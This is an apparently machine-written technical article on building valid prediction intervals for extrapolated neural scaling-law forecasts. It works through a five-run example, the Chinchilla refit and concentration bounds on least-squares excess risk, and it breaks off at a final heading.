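# Valid uncertainty intervals for extrapolated scaling-law forecasts when measurement noise is unequal

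## Scaling-law forecasts and what an interval around one claims

A scaling law is a curve that relates a machine-learning model's performance to the resources used to train it. Performance usually means the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen before, but it can also mean the score on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions. The resources are the model's parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), its training data, and compute (the total number of arithmetic operations in training). Researchers fit the curve to the results of small training runs, called pilot runs, and extend it to the scale of a much larger run that nobody has done yet.

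Some forecasters put a 95% interval around the loss they predict. Such an interval is useful only if intervals built the same way contain the true result about 95% of the time. That can fail because of noise in the pilot runs, because the fitted curve has the wrong shape, or because something changes between the largest pilot run and the target.

### The curve and its uses

The simplest scaling law in common use is a power law with a floor:

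L = E + A·C^(−a)

L is the loss, C is compute, and E is the irreducible loss, which the curve approaches as compute grows without limit. The excess loss is L − E. A sets its size, and the exponent a sets how fast it shrinks as compute grows. Multiplying compute by ten always multiplies the excess loss by 10^(−a), so the excess loss plotted against compute is a straight line on logarithmic axes.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, fitted power laws to transformer language models and found some trends that spanned more than seven orders of magnitude. Their exponent for compute was about 0.05, so ten times the compute lowered the loss by about 11%. They did not include a floor for the loss in their fits, though they expected it to level off above zero. Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, describe the power law as the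 middle of a longer curve. With very little data, a model does no better than a best guess, and with a great deal of data, its loss settles at the floor.

A second form separates the size of the model from the amount of data:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens (words or pieces of words), and A and B are constants that must be fitted again. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the N term as the loss from limited capacity and the D term as the loss from limited data. This form is usually called the Chinchilla law, after a 2022 language model.

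Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) derive one form from the other in *Small-Scale Experiments*. Compute is proportional to N times D, so at a fixed budget, making the model 1% larger leaves about 1% less data. The split is optimal when a small swap of this kind no longer lowers the loss, which happens when α·A/N^α = β·B/D^β. Solving for N and D makes N proportional to C^(β/(α+β)) and D proportional to C^(α/(α+β)). Substituting these into the formula gives an excess loss proportional to C^(−αβ/(α+β)). The compute exponent a is therefore αβ/(α+β), or half of α when α = β.

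Developers extrapolate from small training runs because large ones are expensive. If parameters and data grow at the same rate, compute grows with the square of model size. Lourie and colleagues calculate that one run at one billion parameters then takes as much compute as 64 runs at 134 million or 65,536 runs at 4 million. With a forecast from small runs, a developer can choose between designs, or decide how to divide a budget between data and compute, before spending the money. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi say in *Conformalized Scaling Laws* that decisions based on such forecasts involve hundreds of millions of dollars.

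OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives safety as another motive, arguing that knowing a model's capabilities before training can improve decisions about alignment, safety and deployment. OpenAI fitted a power law with a floor to the losses of models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and the curve accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss. It also forecast the pass rate on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, from models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. That forecast was almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group of problems. Both were point forecasts, and success at one scale gives little idea of how often the method would miss.

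### A model of noisy results

Two training runs at the same scale seldom end at exactly the same loss, since the random seed differs and so may the care that went into tuning. Saumard (2018), in *A concentration inequality for the excess risk in least-squares regression*, uses a standard way of writing this down:

Y_i = g*(X_i) + σ(X_i)ε_i

Y_i is the result of run i and X_i is its scale. For pilot runs, X_i will be u_i, the base-10 logarithm of the run's compute. The function g* gives the true expected result at each scale. The noise is σ(X_i)ε_i, where ε_i is a random term with mean zero and variance one at every scale, so σ(X_i) is the standard deviation of a result at scale X_i. The scales are random in Saumard's setting, whereas a developer chooses them.

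Noise is unequal, or heteroscedastic, when σ varies from one observation to another. Taking logarithms alone can make the noise unequal. Suppose the loss always varies by 0.01 between seeds. The logarithm of the excess loss then has a noise of 0.02 where the excess is 0.5, and 0.04 where the excess has fallen to 0.25. Benchmark scores have further sources of unequal noise, such as differences in the number of questions.

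The assumption that ε_i has mean zero can also fail, because poor tuning can only raise a loss, and it raises the loss of small models more. When Lourie and colleagues sampled training settings at random, 7.9% of them came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. With equal tuning effort, small runs will therefore tend to land further above their best loss than large ones, which biases the slope of the fitted curve. Repeating all the runs with new seeds and averaging the results would not remove this bias.

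A forecaster does not know g* and has to choose a family of curves, such as all power laws with a floor. The family is misspecified if it does not contain g*. In that case, a fit can at best recover the projection g0, the curve in the family that is closest on average to g* over the observed scales. Misspecification is much more serious when extrapolating, because being closest over the observed scales does not limit the gap between g0 and g* at other scales.

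### Five pilot runs

For example, a developer has trained five models with 10^18, 10^18.5, 10^19, 10^19.5 and 10^20 operations, so u = 18, 18.5, 19, 19.5 and 20. She wants a forecast for a run of 10^22 operations, so the target scale u* is 22. That is 100 times the compute of her largest pilot run, a much smaller extrapolation than the factor of 10,000 in OpenAI's loss forecast.

Her response variable is the natural logarithm of the excess loss, Y = ln(L − E), and she knows the floor E. The power law then becomes a straight line in u,

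g(u) = ln A − (a·ln 10)·u,

and the fit is a linear regression with two unknowns and five points. Each result has noise with a standard deviation of 0.02, or about 2% of the excess loss. Unless stated otherwise the noise is equal across runs, independent and normally distributed.

Knowing the floor makes her task much easier than the real one, because a loss forecast far enough beyond the data depends mostly on the estimate of the floor. When Lourie and colleagues fitted the same law to separate samples of runs between 4 and 34 million parameters, the curves agreed well near the data, but the estimates of the floor varied greatly.

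### Three kinds of interval

The developer could want a confidence interval or a prediction interval. A confidence interval at u* = 22 is for the expected value g*(22), which the average result of many runs of 10^22 operations each would approach. A prediction interval is for the result of one new run, so it must also allow for that run's noise. Even if she knew g*(22) exactly, a single run would land within 0.039 of it (1.96 × 0.02) in only 95% of cases.

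A prediction interval can be much wider than a confidence interval. Penn State's *SLR Estimation & Prediction*, a course text on simple linear regression, gives an example using skin cancer deaths and latitude in the United States. At 40 degrees north, the 95% confidence interval for average mortality runs from 144.6 to 155.6 deaths per 10 million people. The 95% prediction interval for a single location runs from 111.2 to 188.9, about seven times as wide. More data can shrink the confidence interval towards zero width, but the prediction interval must still cover the noise in a single observation. The text also restricts both formulas to the range of observed predictor values, and every scaling-law forecast deliberately extrapolates beyond that range.

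A published scaling-law forecast may come with a confidence interval for the fitted curve when a reader would assume a prediction interval for a new model. *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets* (2025) gives 95% confidence intervals for extrapolated performance that account only for uncertainty in the fitted parameters. Even if the curve is right, these intervals are too narrow for predicting the performance of the next model someone trains, by an amount that depends on the case. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) constructs 95% prediction intervals for benchmark scores and attributes most of their width to the scatter of individual results rather than to estimation error, so a confidence interval would omit most of that width.

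In the statistician Jerzy Neyman's definition, the 95% describes the procedure, which generates intervals that contain the true value in 95% of repeated samples. Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015), in *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals*, warn against applying that figure to a single interval already computed, and show why with a deliberately silly procedure. It takes two independent observations from a continuous population and reports the whole number line as the interval for the mean if the first is larger, and an empty interval otherwise. This procedure has exactly 50% coverage, yet anyone who sees the interval knows for certain whether it contains the mean.

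A credible interval, the Bayesian counterpart, does attach a probability to the computed interval. *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*, from the European Food Safety Authority, defines it as a range that has a specified probability of including the true value. To compute one for g*(22) or for the new run, the forecaster needs a model of the noise and a prior, which is a distribution over the possible curves before seeing any results. If the prior or the family of curves is badly wrong, 95% credible intervals are not guaranteed to contain the truth 95% of the time.

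### Coverage at one scale, at several, and on average

Coverage is the share of repeated uses in which an interval contains its target quantity. The nominal level is the stated coverage, such as 90% or 95%. In the example, one repeated use of a prediction interval would involve training the five pilot models again with fresh seeds, refitting the line, computing the interval at u* = 22, training a new model with 10^22 operations and checking whether its result falls inside. The long-run share of results that fall inside is the coverage at that one scale. Repeating this with real training runs is too expensive, so researchers simulate it or pool forecasts from many different runs.

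Joint coverage is a stricter measure because it requires several intervals to all contain their results in the same repetition. If k intervals are independent and each has 95% coverage, the chance that all of them contain their results is 0.95^k, which is 90% for two intervals, 77% for five and 60% for ten. Intervals from one fitted curve are not independent, because an error in the slope shifts every forecast in the same direction, so their joint coverage will usually be higher than 0.95^k. A forecaster who wants a guarantee without working out the dependence can use the Bonferroni adjustment, which divides the permitted 5% of misses among the intervals. Ten intervals would then each need a level of 99.5%. *Interpretable Multivariate Conformal Prediction with Fast Transductive Standardization* (2025) describes the adjustment as conservative, meaning that it makes the intervals wider than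 necessary.

The distinction between individual and joint coverage matters when interpreting reported failures. In a simulation by Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, least-squares intervals with a nominal level of 95% had a joint coverage of about 61% at scales beyond the fitted range. Ten independent intervals, each with exactly 95% coverage, would have a joint coverage of about 60%. Errors from a shared curve should push joint coverage higher, so 61% suggests that coverage at individual scales is below 95%, but it doesn't show by how much.

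Pooling forecasts can also hide poor coverage at large scales. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes marginal coverage, which is an average over all cases, from conditional coverage, which must hold at each value of the predictor. It gives the example of a doctor whose predictions are right for 95% of patients overall but for none of the patients under 25. The same can happen with scale. Suppose that 96 of 100 forecasts are for runs near the pilot scales and four are for runs a hundred times larger. A method whose intervals cover 95 of the 96 outcomes near the pilot scales and none of the four larger ones has 95% marginal coverage, but it is useless to the developer in the example, who needs coverage conditional on u* = 22. When the predictor varies continuously, no method can guarantee conditional coverage for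 every possible distribution without intervals of infinite expected length, so any useful guarantee at the target must rest on some assumption about the curve or the noise.

### Four parts of the forecast error

Write Y* for the result of the new run, ĝ for the fitted curve, and g_T for the relation that actually holds when the large run takes place. The error of the forecast is then an exact sum of four parts:

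Y* − ĝ(u*) = (Y* − g_T(u*)) + (g0(u*) − ĝ(u*)) + (g*(u*) − g0(u*)) + (g_T(u*) − g*(u*))

From left to right, these are the noise in the new run, the estimation error, the error from a wrong curve, and the change in the relation at the target.

In the example, the noise in the new run has a standard deviation of 0.02 if a run of 10^22 operations is as noisy as the pilot runs. More pilot data does not reduce this noise. Estimation error comes from the noise in the five pilot results, which shifts and tilts the fitted line. This error shrinks with more pilot runs and grows with distance from the pilot scales. A standard prediction interval accounts for these two parts and assumes that the other two are zero.

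A curve with the wrong form can fit the pilot runs well and still predict larger runs badly. *InfoLaw* (2026) compares a traditional power law with a formula that also accounts for data quality and repetition, fitting both to models with 252 million to 1.2 billion parameters. For larger models, the traditional law predicted losses that were too low, and the error grew with compute.

The relation itself changes when the large run differs in kind from the pilot runs. As Bryant and Liu (2026) point out in *Practical Scaling Laws*, a fitted law holds for one family of architectures, one distribution of training data and one training recipe. A developer who runs short of fresh text at 10^22 operations and repeats old text no longer meets those conditions, and her five pilot results don't reflect the change.

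Extra pilot runs at the same five scales reduce neither of these last two errors, and they can make the interval's coverage worse. Suppose a wrong curve puts the forecast 0.1 too low at u* = 22. With enough pilot runs, the estimation error nearly vanishes and the 95% prediction interval narrows to ±0.039. The interval's centre is still five standard deviations from the truth, so it would contain the new run's result only about once in 850 attempts.

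## The least-squares interval and how it grows with distance

When the floor is known, the developer's power law is a straight line in u, so she can use the textbook interval for a straight line. The interval's formula also shows how much each pilot run affects the forecast and how fast uncertainty grows with distance.

### The forecast as a weighted sum

Least squares picks the line with the smallest sum of squared vertical distances to the five points. Write ū for the average of the pilot scales, Ȳ for the average result, and S for the sum of the squared deviations (u_j − ū)². The fitted slope is

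b̂ = Σ(u_j − ū)Y_j / S,

and the line passes through the point (ū, Ȳ), so the forecast is

ĝ(u*) = Ȳ + b̂(u* − ū).

Both Ȳ and b̂ are weighted sums of the pilot results, which makes the forecast a weighted sum too:

ĝ(u*) = Σh_jY_j, where h_j = 1/n + (u_j − ū)(u* − ū)/S.

The forecast weight h_j is how much the forecast moves when pilot result j moves by one unit. The 1/n term is run j's effect on the overall height of the line, and the rest is its effect on the slope, multiplied by the distance to the target.

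In the example, n = 5, ū = 19, S = 2.5 and u* − ū = 3. The weights, from the smallest run to the largest, are −1.0, −0.4, 0.2, 0.8 and 1.4. They add up to 1, so an error common to all five runs shifts the forecast by the same amount. If only the largest run comes out 0.02 too high, the forecast rises by 0.028, whereas the same error in the middle run raises it by 0.004. If only the smallest run comes out too high, the forecast falls because the fitted line becomes steeper.

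Lourie and colleagues use these weights to trace how tuning errors affect a forecast. Suppose poor tuning leaves the developer's two smallest runs 0.06 and 0.03 too high. This lowers the forecast by 0.06 + 0.012 = 0.072, so her prediction of the large run's excess loss is about 7% too low. They also show that when runs are equally spaced, the weights don't depend on the size of the spacing, so the distance to the target matters only relative to the spread of the pilot runs. For example, five runs a factor of ten apart, with a target four steps beyond the largest, would have exactly the weights above.

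### From the weights to an interval

If the five errors are independent and all have standard deviation σ, the variance of the forecast is σ²Σh_j². The squared weights in the example add up to 3.8, so the standard deviation of the forecast is 0.02 × √3.8 = 0.039. In general,

Σh_j² = 1/n + (u* − ū)²/S.

The developer would normally have to estimate σ from the residuals, the vertical distances between her results and the line. The usual estimate s² is the sum of the squared residuals divided by n − 2, since the line has two fitted parameters. An estimate from so few points is itself uncertain, and Student's t distribution allows for this with a larger multiplier. With three degrees of freedom (five results minus two parameters), the multiplier for 95% is 3.182 instead of the familiar 1.96. The two intervals are

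confidence interval: ĝ(u*) ± t·s·√(1/n + (u* − ū)²/S)

prediction interval: ĝ(u*) ± t·s·√(1 + 1/n + (u* − ū)²/S)

The extra 1 in the prediction interval accounts for the new run's own noise. If s equals the true value, 0.02, the intervals at different targets are as follows.

| Compute of the new run | Σh_j² | 95% confidence interval | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^19 (centre of the pilot runs) | 0.2 | ±0.028 | ±0.070 |
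| 10^20 (largest pilot run) | 0.6 | ±0.049 | ±0.080 |
| 10^21 | 1.8 | ±0.085 | ±0.106 |
| 10^22 (the target) | 3.8 | ±0.124 | ±0.139 |
| 10^24 | 10.2 | ±0.203 | ±0.213 |

These figures are in units of the logarithm of the excess loss. At the target, the prediction interval runs from 13% below the forecast excess loss to 15% above it. Noise in the new run accounts for most of the prediction interval's width at the centre but little of it at 10^22, where the confidence interval is nearly as wide.

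Far from the pilot runs, the confidence interval widens almost linearly, by about 0.04 for every further factor of ten in compute. At 10,000 times the compute of the largest pilot run, which is the ratio in OpenAI's loss forecast for GPT-4, the prediction interval is only ±0.213. The growth is surprisingly slow because the formula assumes a straight line, so only the effect of an error in the slope can grow with distance.

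The width also varies a lot from one study to the next. With three degrees of freedom, s falls between 0.005 and 0.035 in 95% of repetitions, so the prediction interval at the target could be as narrow as ±0.037 or as wide as ±0.246. The t multiplier is large enough to give 95% coverage over all repetitions. If the developer instead used 1.96 with her estimated s, her coverage would be about 86%.

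### What the 95% depends on

The formula for the weights is algebra and holds for any five numbers. The interval's 95% coverage, however, requires that the true relation be a straight line in u and that the errors be independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and equal variance.

If the relation is a straight line and the noise has mean zero, the forecast equals the true value on average. If the relation curves, the forecast's average is the projection g0 instead.

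Errors are not independent when, for example, a forecaster takes several points from different stages of a single training run, because those points share a random seed and an early history. If neighbouring errors in the example have a correlation of 0.5, and the correlation halves with every further step, the variance of the forecast at u* = 22 is 25% higher than the formula gives. Worse, s² averages only about half of σ², because neighbouring errors in the same direction tilt or shift the line instead of scattering around it. Together, these effects make the interval about a third narrower than it should be.

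The formula multiplies Σh_j² by a single σ², so it assumes that every run has the same noise variance. This assumption matters because noise in the smallest and largest runs affects the forecast far more than noise in the middle runs.

Normality matters most for prediction intervals. With many pilot runs, the estimation error is close to normal for most kinds of noise, because it is a sum of many small contributions. But the forecast error also includes the new run's noise, and adding pilot runs does not change the distribution of that noise. Training noise may well have a long upper tail, because an instability can ruin a run and no comparable accident can greatly improve one.

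### Curved fits and the delta method

Most scaling laws do not reduce to a straight line, because the forecaster has to estimate the floor along with the other parameters. The usual interval for these laws comes from the delta method, which replaces the curve with its best linear approximation in the parameters.

The forecaster first fits the parameters by nonlinear least squares. She then computes how much each fitted pilot result would change if each parameter changed slightly, and collects these derivatives in a matrix J, the Jacobian, with one row per run and one column per parameter. The covariance matrix of the parameter estimates is approximately s²(JᵀJ)⁻¹. Finally, she computes the same derivatives for the forecast at the target, as a vector d, and the variance of the forecast is approximately

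dᵀ · s²(JᵀJ)⁻¹ · d.

This gives exactly the confidence interval above for a straight line, but for a curve it is accurate only if the parameter errors are small enough for the linear approximation to hold. *Conformalized Physics-Informed Weak Regression for Parameter Estimation in Epidemic Models* (2026) applies the method to models of disease spread and notes that its standard errors treat the residuals as white noise, so the method still assumes independence and equal variance.

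*Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets* uses the delta method to extrapolate a benchmark. It fits the error rate on ImageNet, an image classification test, with the curve A(C + B)^(−α) + E, where C is compute. B flattens the curve at very low compute, where a model can only guess. For a CLIP model trained on 12.8 billion image-text pairs, the forecast accuracy was 79.6%, with a 95% interval from 78.8% to 80.4%. An earlier study had measured 79.2%, which is inside the interval. For a MaMMUT model trained on the same number of pairs, the forecast was 82.0%, with an interval from 81.5% to 82.6%. The trained model reached 80.3%, which is below the forecast by about three times the half-width of the interval.

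The paper attributes the shortfall to repeated data. The dataset has only 1.4 billion pairs, so the large run went through it about nine times, while the runs used to fit the curve repeated it less than three times. This is plausible, since the CLIP model repeated the data just as often and also fell below its forecast. But it fell short by only 0.4 points, so repetition would have to hurt MaMMUT much more than CLIP.

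Another problem is that the fit uses only the lowest error rate at each level of compute. The best of several noisy results tends to be better than the expected result, so the noise around the curve no longer has mean zero. The delta method does not correct for this.

### Why the floor dominates far forecasts

Suppose the developer no longer knows E and has to estimate it from her five runs. The compute exponent is 0.178, which is realistic for language models, and the noise is still 2% of the excess loss. If she weights the runs by their noise, the delta method gives the forecast loss at 10^22 a standard error of 28% of the excess loss, compared with 3.9% when E was known. She also has only two degrees of freedom left, so the multiplier rises to 4.303, and the 95% confidence interval is ±122% of the excess loss. Even if her forecast is exactly right, the lower end of this interval is below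 the true floor E, which the expected loss cannot go below. The linear approximation is no longer valid, and five runs over two orders of magnitude are not enough to fit this curve.

Over the pilot range, a curve with a higher floor and a steeper decline is almost the same as the original fit. Raising the floor by a tenth of the excess loss at 10^19 and refitting the other two parameters changes the fitted results by only about 0.5% of the excess loss, far less than the noise, but raises the forecast at 10^22 by about 12%. Further out, the power-law term shrinks toward zero, so the error in the forecast approaches the error in the estimated floor.

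An interval that treats the floor as known omits the uncertainty from estimating it, which is tied to the amplitude and the slope. Zhao and Ren draw a 90% band that widens with distance, and they state that it is conditional on a fixed floor.

More runs help less than one might hope. Lourie and colleagues used 128 runs at 4, 8, 17 and 34 million parameters for each of the estimates that agreed near the data but disagreed about the floor. They conclude that estimates of the floor are unreliable until the loss curve begins to flatten, and that comparing two models by extrapolating far enough means comparing two such estimates.

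For example, Lourie and colleagues compared two transformer designs. Pre-norm models normalise the input to each layer's main operation, while post-norm models normalise after adding the operation's output back to its input. When they gave each design its own floor, the fitted curves had post-norm overtaking pre-norm somewhere beyond the tested sizes. When they required a common floor, pre-norm stayed ahead. Both fits predicted performance at a held-out size of 134 million parameters about equally well, so the researchers could not tell from the data which design would perform better at large scale. They still favoured pre-norm, partly because it scaled better near the tested sizes and was easier to tune.

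Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, measured this ambiguity by searching for very different curves that fit the same runs almost equally well. In a synthetic example, they found two curves with fitting errors within 1% of the minimum. At 300 times the training range, the curves differed by a factor of 74.6 in the compute needed to reach the same loss. On four sets of real runs, the corresponding factors were between 14 and 146 for curves that fit at least as well as the one from the standard procedure. The developer's prediction interval with a known floor, ±0.139, amounts to a factor of only about 2.2 in compute in either direction.

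Some of the spread in the real data comes from poor optimisation, since the standard fits had errors 2% to 180% above the minimum. The ranges are also not statistical intervals, because a curve within 1% of the best fit has no particular probability of being true, and Mlodozeniec and Frei do not model the randomness of the runs. Their search does show that a close fit to the pilot runs is not evidence for any single forecast far beyond them.

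The law with separate terms for parameters and data can suffer from another ambiguity. Developers often train all their pilot models with the same number of tokens per parameter, so that D = kN. If α and β are equal, the law then collapses to

L = E + (A + B·k^(−α))/N^α,

and the runs determine only the sum in brackets, never A and B separately. Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, prove that as α and β approach each other, the confidence interval for A widens at least in proportion to 1/|α − β|, relative to the interval for the combined coefficient. Forecasts for the same ratio can still be good, but they deteriorate sharply at other ratios.

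Adding terms to make the curve more realistic makes the fit less stable. According to *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026), fitting a floor plus three power-law terms to a narrow range of pilot sizes is severely ill-conditioned, so tiny changes in the data produce huge changes in the parameters. The paper suggests using a wider range of pilot sizes or a simpler curve.

### The Chinchilla refit

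The best-known failure of a published scaling-law interval is in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), the paper that introduced Chinchilla, and it was unrelated to these premises. The paper reported on over 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters. One of its three methods fitted the Chinchilla law by minimising the Huber loss, which treats small residuals as least squares does but gives outliers less influence. The fit yielded the exponent β/(α+β), which sets how fast the optimal model size grows with compute, with a published interval of 0.454 to 0.455.

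In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce the fit. They did not have the data, so they recovered 245 runs from a figure in the original paper, reading compute and model size from each point's position and loss from its colour. The colour scale limited the accuracy of the losses to about 0.01. They left out five outliers with very little training data per parameter and refitted the law to the other 240 runs.

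They estimated the exponent at 0.513, with a standard error of 0.018 from a bootstrap (resampling the runs and refitting 4,000 times). That corresponds to an 80% interval about 0.05 wide, roughly 50 times as wide as the published one. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of runs, so an interval as narrow as the published one would need about 50² = 2,500 times as many runs, or 600,000 in total, whereas the original team probably had fewer than 500.

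A lead Chinchilla author later explained that the team had averaged the Huber loss over the runs instead of summing it. This made the objective hundreds of times smaller, so the optimiser stopped before it reached the minimum. It also stopped early in every bootstrap refit, when the parameters had barely moved from their starting values. The refits therefore agreed closely, and the team mistook that agreement for precision.

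This explanation makes it unlikely that reading data from a figure caused the narrow interval. It also means that a forecaster can meet every statistical assumption and still publish a badly wrong interval because of a numerical error. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) argues that occasional optimiser failures may be the most serious practical risk in fitting these laws, since a team usually does a scaling study only once and has no repeat to compare it with.

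The corrected fit also changed the law itself:

| | Published | Refitted (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.693 | 1.817 (0.03) |
| A | 406 | 482 (125) |
| α | 0.339 | 0.348 (0.02) |
| B | 411 | 2,085 (1,293) |
| β | 0.285 | 0.366 (0.02) |

The two floors are about four standard errors apart, but the laws can predict almost the same loss within the range of the original runs. For a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, both predict 2.53, with a difference of less than 0.001. For Chinchilla itself, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the published law predicts 1.92 and the refitted law 1.97. As models and datasets grow without limit, the gap approaches the difference between the floors, 0.12.

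The coefficient B is too uncertain to mean much by itself. When Besiroglu and colleagues put the five outliers back, B rose to 12,530 with a standard error of 61,650, while the exponent for optimal model size stayed at 0.51. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28, as the main text of the Chinchilla paper does, inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens.

The refit removed a contradiction in the original paper. The published law implied an optimum of about 70 tokens per parameter, but the team had trained Chinchilla with 20, consistent with its two other methods. The refitted law gives about 20, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that this figure holds under three ways of counting parameters. But even with a properly converged fit to 240 runs, the 80% interval widens with compute. For training runs of 10^26 operations or more, Besiroglu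 and colleagues found the data compatible with 4 to 40 tokens per parameter.

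## What concentration bounds on excess risk guarantee

The textbook interval assumes normal noise with the same variance in every run. Concentration inequalities need neither assumption. They bound the probability that a random quantity differs from a fixed value by more than a given amount, and they hold for a finite number of observations. In least-squares theory the quantity is often the excess risk, which is the expected squared error of the fitted curve ĝ minus that of the projection g0, on a new observation from the same distribution as the pilot runs.

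A bound on excess risk can allow for unequal noise, but it covers only the average error over the observed scales. The developer needs a forecast interval for the error at one scale, 100 times beyond those observed, and the bound alone does not provide it.

### Saumard's theorem

Saumard treats the runs as independent draws of scale and result from one distribution. The noise level σ(X) can vary with scale, but every result and every curve in the fitted family must lie within fixed limits. The family must also be convex, meaning that any weighted average of two of its curves is also in the family. Convexity guarantees that the projection is unique and that a curve's excess risk is at least its squared distance from the projection.

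The distance ‖ĝ − g0‖, or average error, is the root-mean-square gap between the two curves, with each scale weighted by how often it occurs. In a linear family, such as all straight lines, the square of the average error is exactly the excess risk.

The theorem also has two technical conditions. Chance fluctuations among curves within distance s of g0 must be at most proportional to s/√n, and those curves must stay within a fixed multiple of s of g0 at every observed scale. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

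|‖ĝ − g0‖ − s̃0| ≤ max{c₁·s̃0/n^(1/4), c₀·(√r + r)}, where r = [ln(1/δ) + ln(1 + K√n)]/n.

s̃0 is the concentration point, a fixed value around which the average error clusters across repetitions. K and c₀ depend on the limits on results and curves, and c₁ depends on the two technical conditions. The ratio of the first term in the maximum to s̃0 shrinks as n^(−1/4), so it halves when the number of observations grows 16-fold. The other term is small relative to s̃0 only if s̃0 is well above √(ln n/n), which requires a family with many free coefficients.

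The inequality is two-sided, so it also rules out an average error far below s̃0. Saumard wants this lower bound for model selection, the choice between families of different sizes, because upper bounds alone are too imprecise to show whether a selection method is close to optimal.

### Why the average error settles near one value

The proof compares the squared error of a candidate curve g with that of the projection:

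(Y − g)² − (Y − g0)² = −2(Y − g0)(g − g0) + (g − g0)².

In any one sample, the average of the right-hand side differs from its expected value by chance. Let F(s) be the largest amount by which chance lowers the apparent squared error of any curve within distance s of g0. In a linear family, a curve at distance s has true excess risk s², so the least-squares fit lies at the distance where s² − F(s) is smallest.

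The linear part, −2(Y − g0)(g − g0), contains the noise. F_ℓ(s) is the expected size of the largest fluctuation in this part alone, and Saumard defines s̃0 as the distance that minimises s² − F_ℓ(s). Because F_ℓ is concave, s² − F_ℓ(s) exceeds its minimum by at least (s − s̃0)² at any other distance s. Standard inequalities for the maximum of many random averages show that F(s) is rarely far from its expected value, so a fit far from s̃0 would require an improbably large fluctuation.

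The quadratic part, (g − g0)², contains no noise. It fluctuates only because a random sample of scales can include too few from the regions where g and g0 differ most. This effect is of order c₁²s²/√n. Setting (s − s̃0)² equal to that amount near s̃0 gives a deviation of c₁·s̃0/n^(1/4), which explains the unusual rate. *On concentration for (regularized) empirical risk minimization* (2015) used a related argument, but for least squares with random scales it required knowing their distribution. Saumard removes that requirement by handling the quadratic part separately.

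### How large the average error is

The theorem gives no explicit value for s̃0. An earlier paper, Saumard (2012), in *Optimal upper and lower bounds for the true and empirical excess risks*, derives the leading term of the excess risk for linear families:

excess risk ≈ (1/n) × the average over X of [σ²(X) + (g0(X) − g*(X))²]·κ²(X).

The factor κ(u) is the largest possible gap at scale u between a curve in the family and the projection when their average distance is 1. For a straight line, with each pilot scale counted equally,

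κ²(u) = 1 + (u − ū)²/(S/n).

At the developer's five pilot scales, κ² is 3, 1.5, 1, 1.5 and 3. The average is 2, the number of coefficients in a straight line. In general, the average equals the number of coefficients, so with equal noise and a correct family of p coefficients, the excess risk is about pσ²/n. In the example, that is 2 × 0.0004/5 = 0.00016, an average error of 0.013. *Exact minimax risk for linear least squares* (2019) gives pσ²/n as the standard bound for fixed scales and notes that it measures the risk only at the observed points.

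By the same formula, doubling the noise to 0.04 in either the smallest or the largest run raises the expected squared average error by 90%. Doubling it in the middle run instead raises that error by 30%. The forecast itself is more sensitive to noise in the largest run than in the smallest.

Saumard proves that, for large samples, the true excess risk is within a factor 1 ± ε of the leading term, where ε shrinks towards zero as n grows. The upper and lower bounds each hold with probability at least 1 − 5n^(−α), for any α fixed in advance. The number of coefficients p must lie between multiples of (ln n)² and n/(ln n)². The proof also requires that the results are bounded, that the noise never vanishes, that the fitted curve approaches the projection at every observed scale, and that the family has a basis of functions that are each concentrated on a small part of the range.

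Saumard verifies these conditions for histograms, which are constant on each of many short intervals, and for piecewise polynomials. A histogram fitted between 10^18 and 10^20 operations can't be used to extrapolate to 10^22, because it has no value where no pilot run falls in an interval. For small families, which can include straight lines, the 2012 paper gives only an upper bound proportional to max(p, ln n)/n, without the constant of proportionality.

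### From the theorem to a forecast interval

To get an interval at u* = 22 from the 2018 theorem, the developer would have to meet its premises, find numerical values for its constants, convert its bound on average error into a bound on the error at one scale, and bound the error relative to the truth instead of the projection.

The theorem does not apply directly because she chose her five scales instead of drawing them at random, but fixed scales make the problem easier. If the error is averaged over exactly the scales she used, the quadratic part of the proof does not fluctuate, so the difficulty Saumard overcame does not arise. For a straight line with normal noise of equal variance, she can compute the distribution of the error directly. The squared average error is σ²/n times a chi-squared variable with two degrees of freedom, and it is below 0.022² in 95% of repetitions.

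The requirement that results be bounded is harder to meet. The example has normal noise, which is unbounded. Real losses are bounded, but the developer works with ln(L − E), which falls without limit as a loss approaches the floor. She could restrict the theorem to results within some range and accept a small probability that a run lands outside it. The bound's constants would then depend on that range.

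Power laws with a floor do not form a convex family. For example, the average of two power laws with exponents 0.1 and 0.3 bends on logarithmic axes and is not a power law. Without convexity, two quite different curves can be equally close to the truth, and small changes in the data can move the fit from one to the other. The developer avoids this problem because she knows the floor, so her family consists of straight lines. She also has to limit their height and slope to keep the family bounded. A forecaster who doesn't know the floor could hold the exponent fixed instead, since E + A·C^(−a) is linear in E and A once a is given.

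The constants are a bigger obstacle. Saumard shows that c₀ exists and depends only on the limits on results and curves, but does not compute it. Suppose that the developer's results and curves all lie between −1 and 1 after she subtracts a constant. Then K = 4 is valid, and with n = 5 and δ = 0.05, √r + r is about 2.1. Even if c₀ were as small as 1, the theorem would permit an average error of about 2.1, a factor of eight in the excess loss, although the noise in her runs is only 2%. The bound is loose because this term depends on the range of possible results, which is far larger than the noise.

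### From an average error to an error at the target

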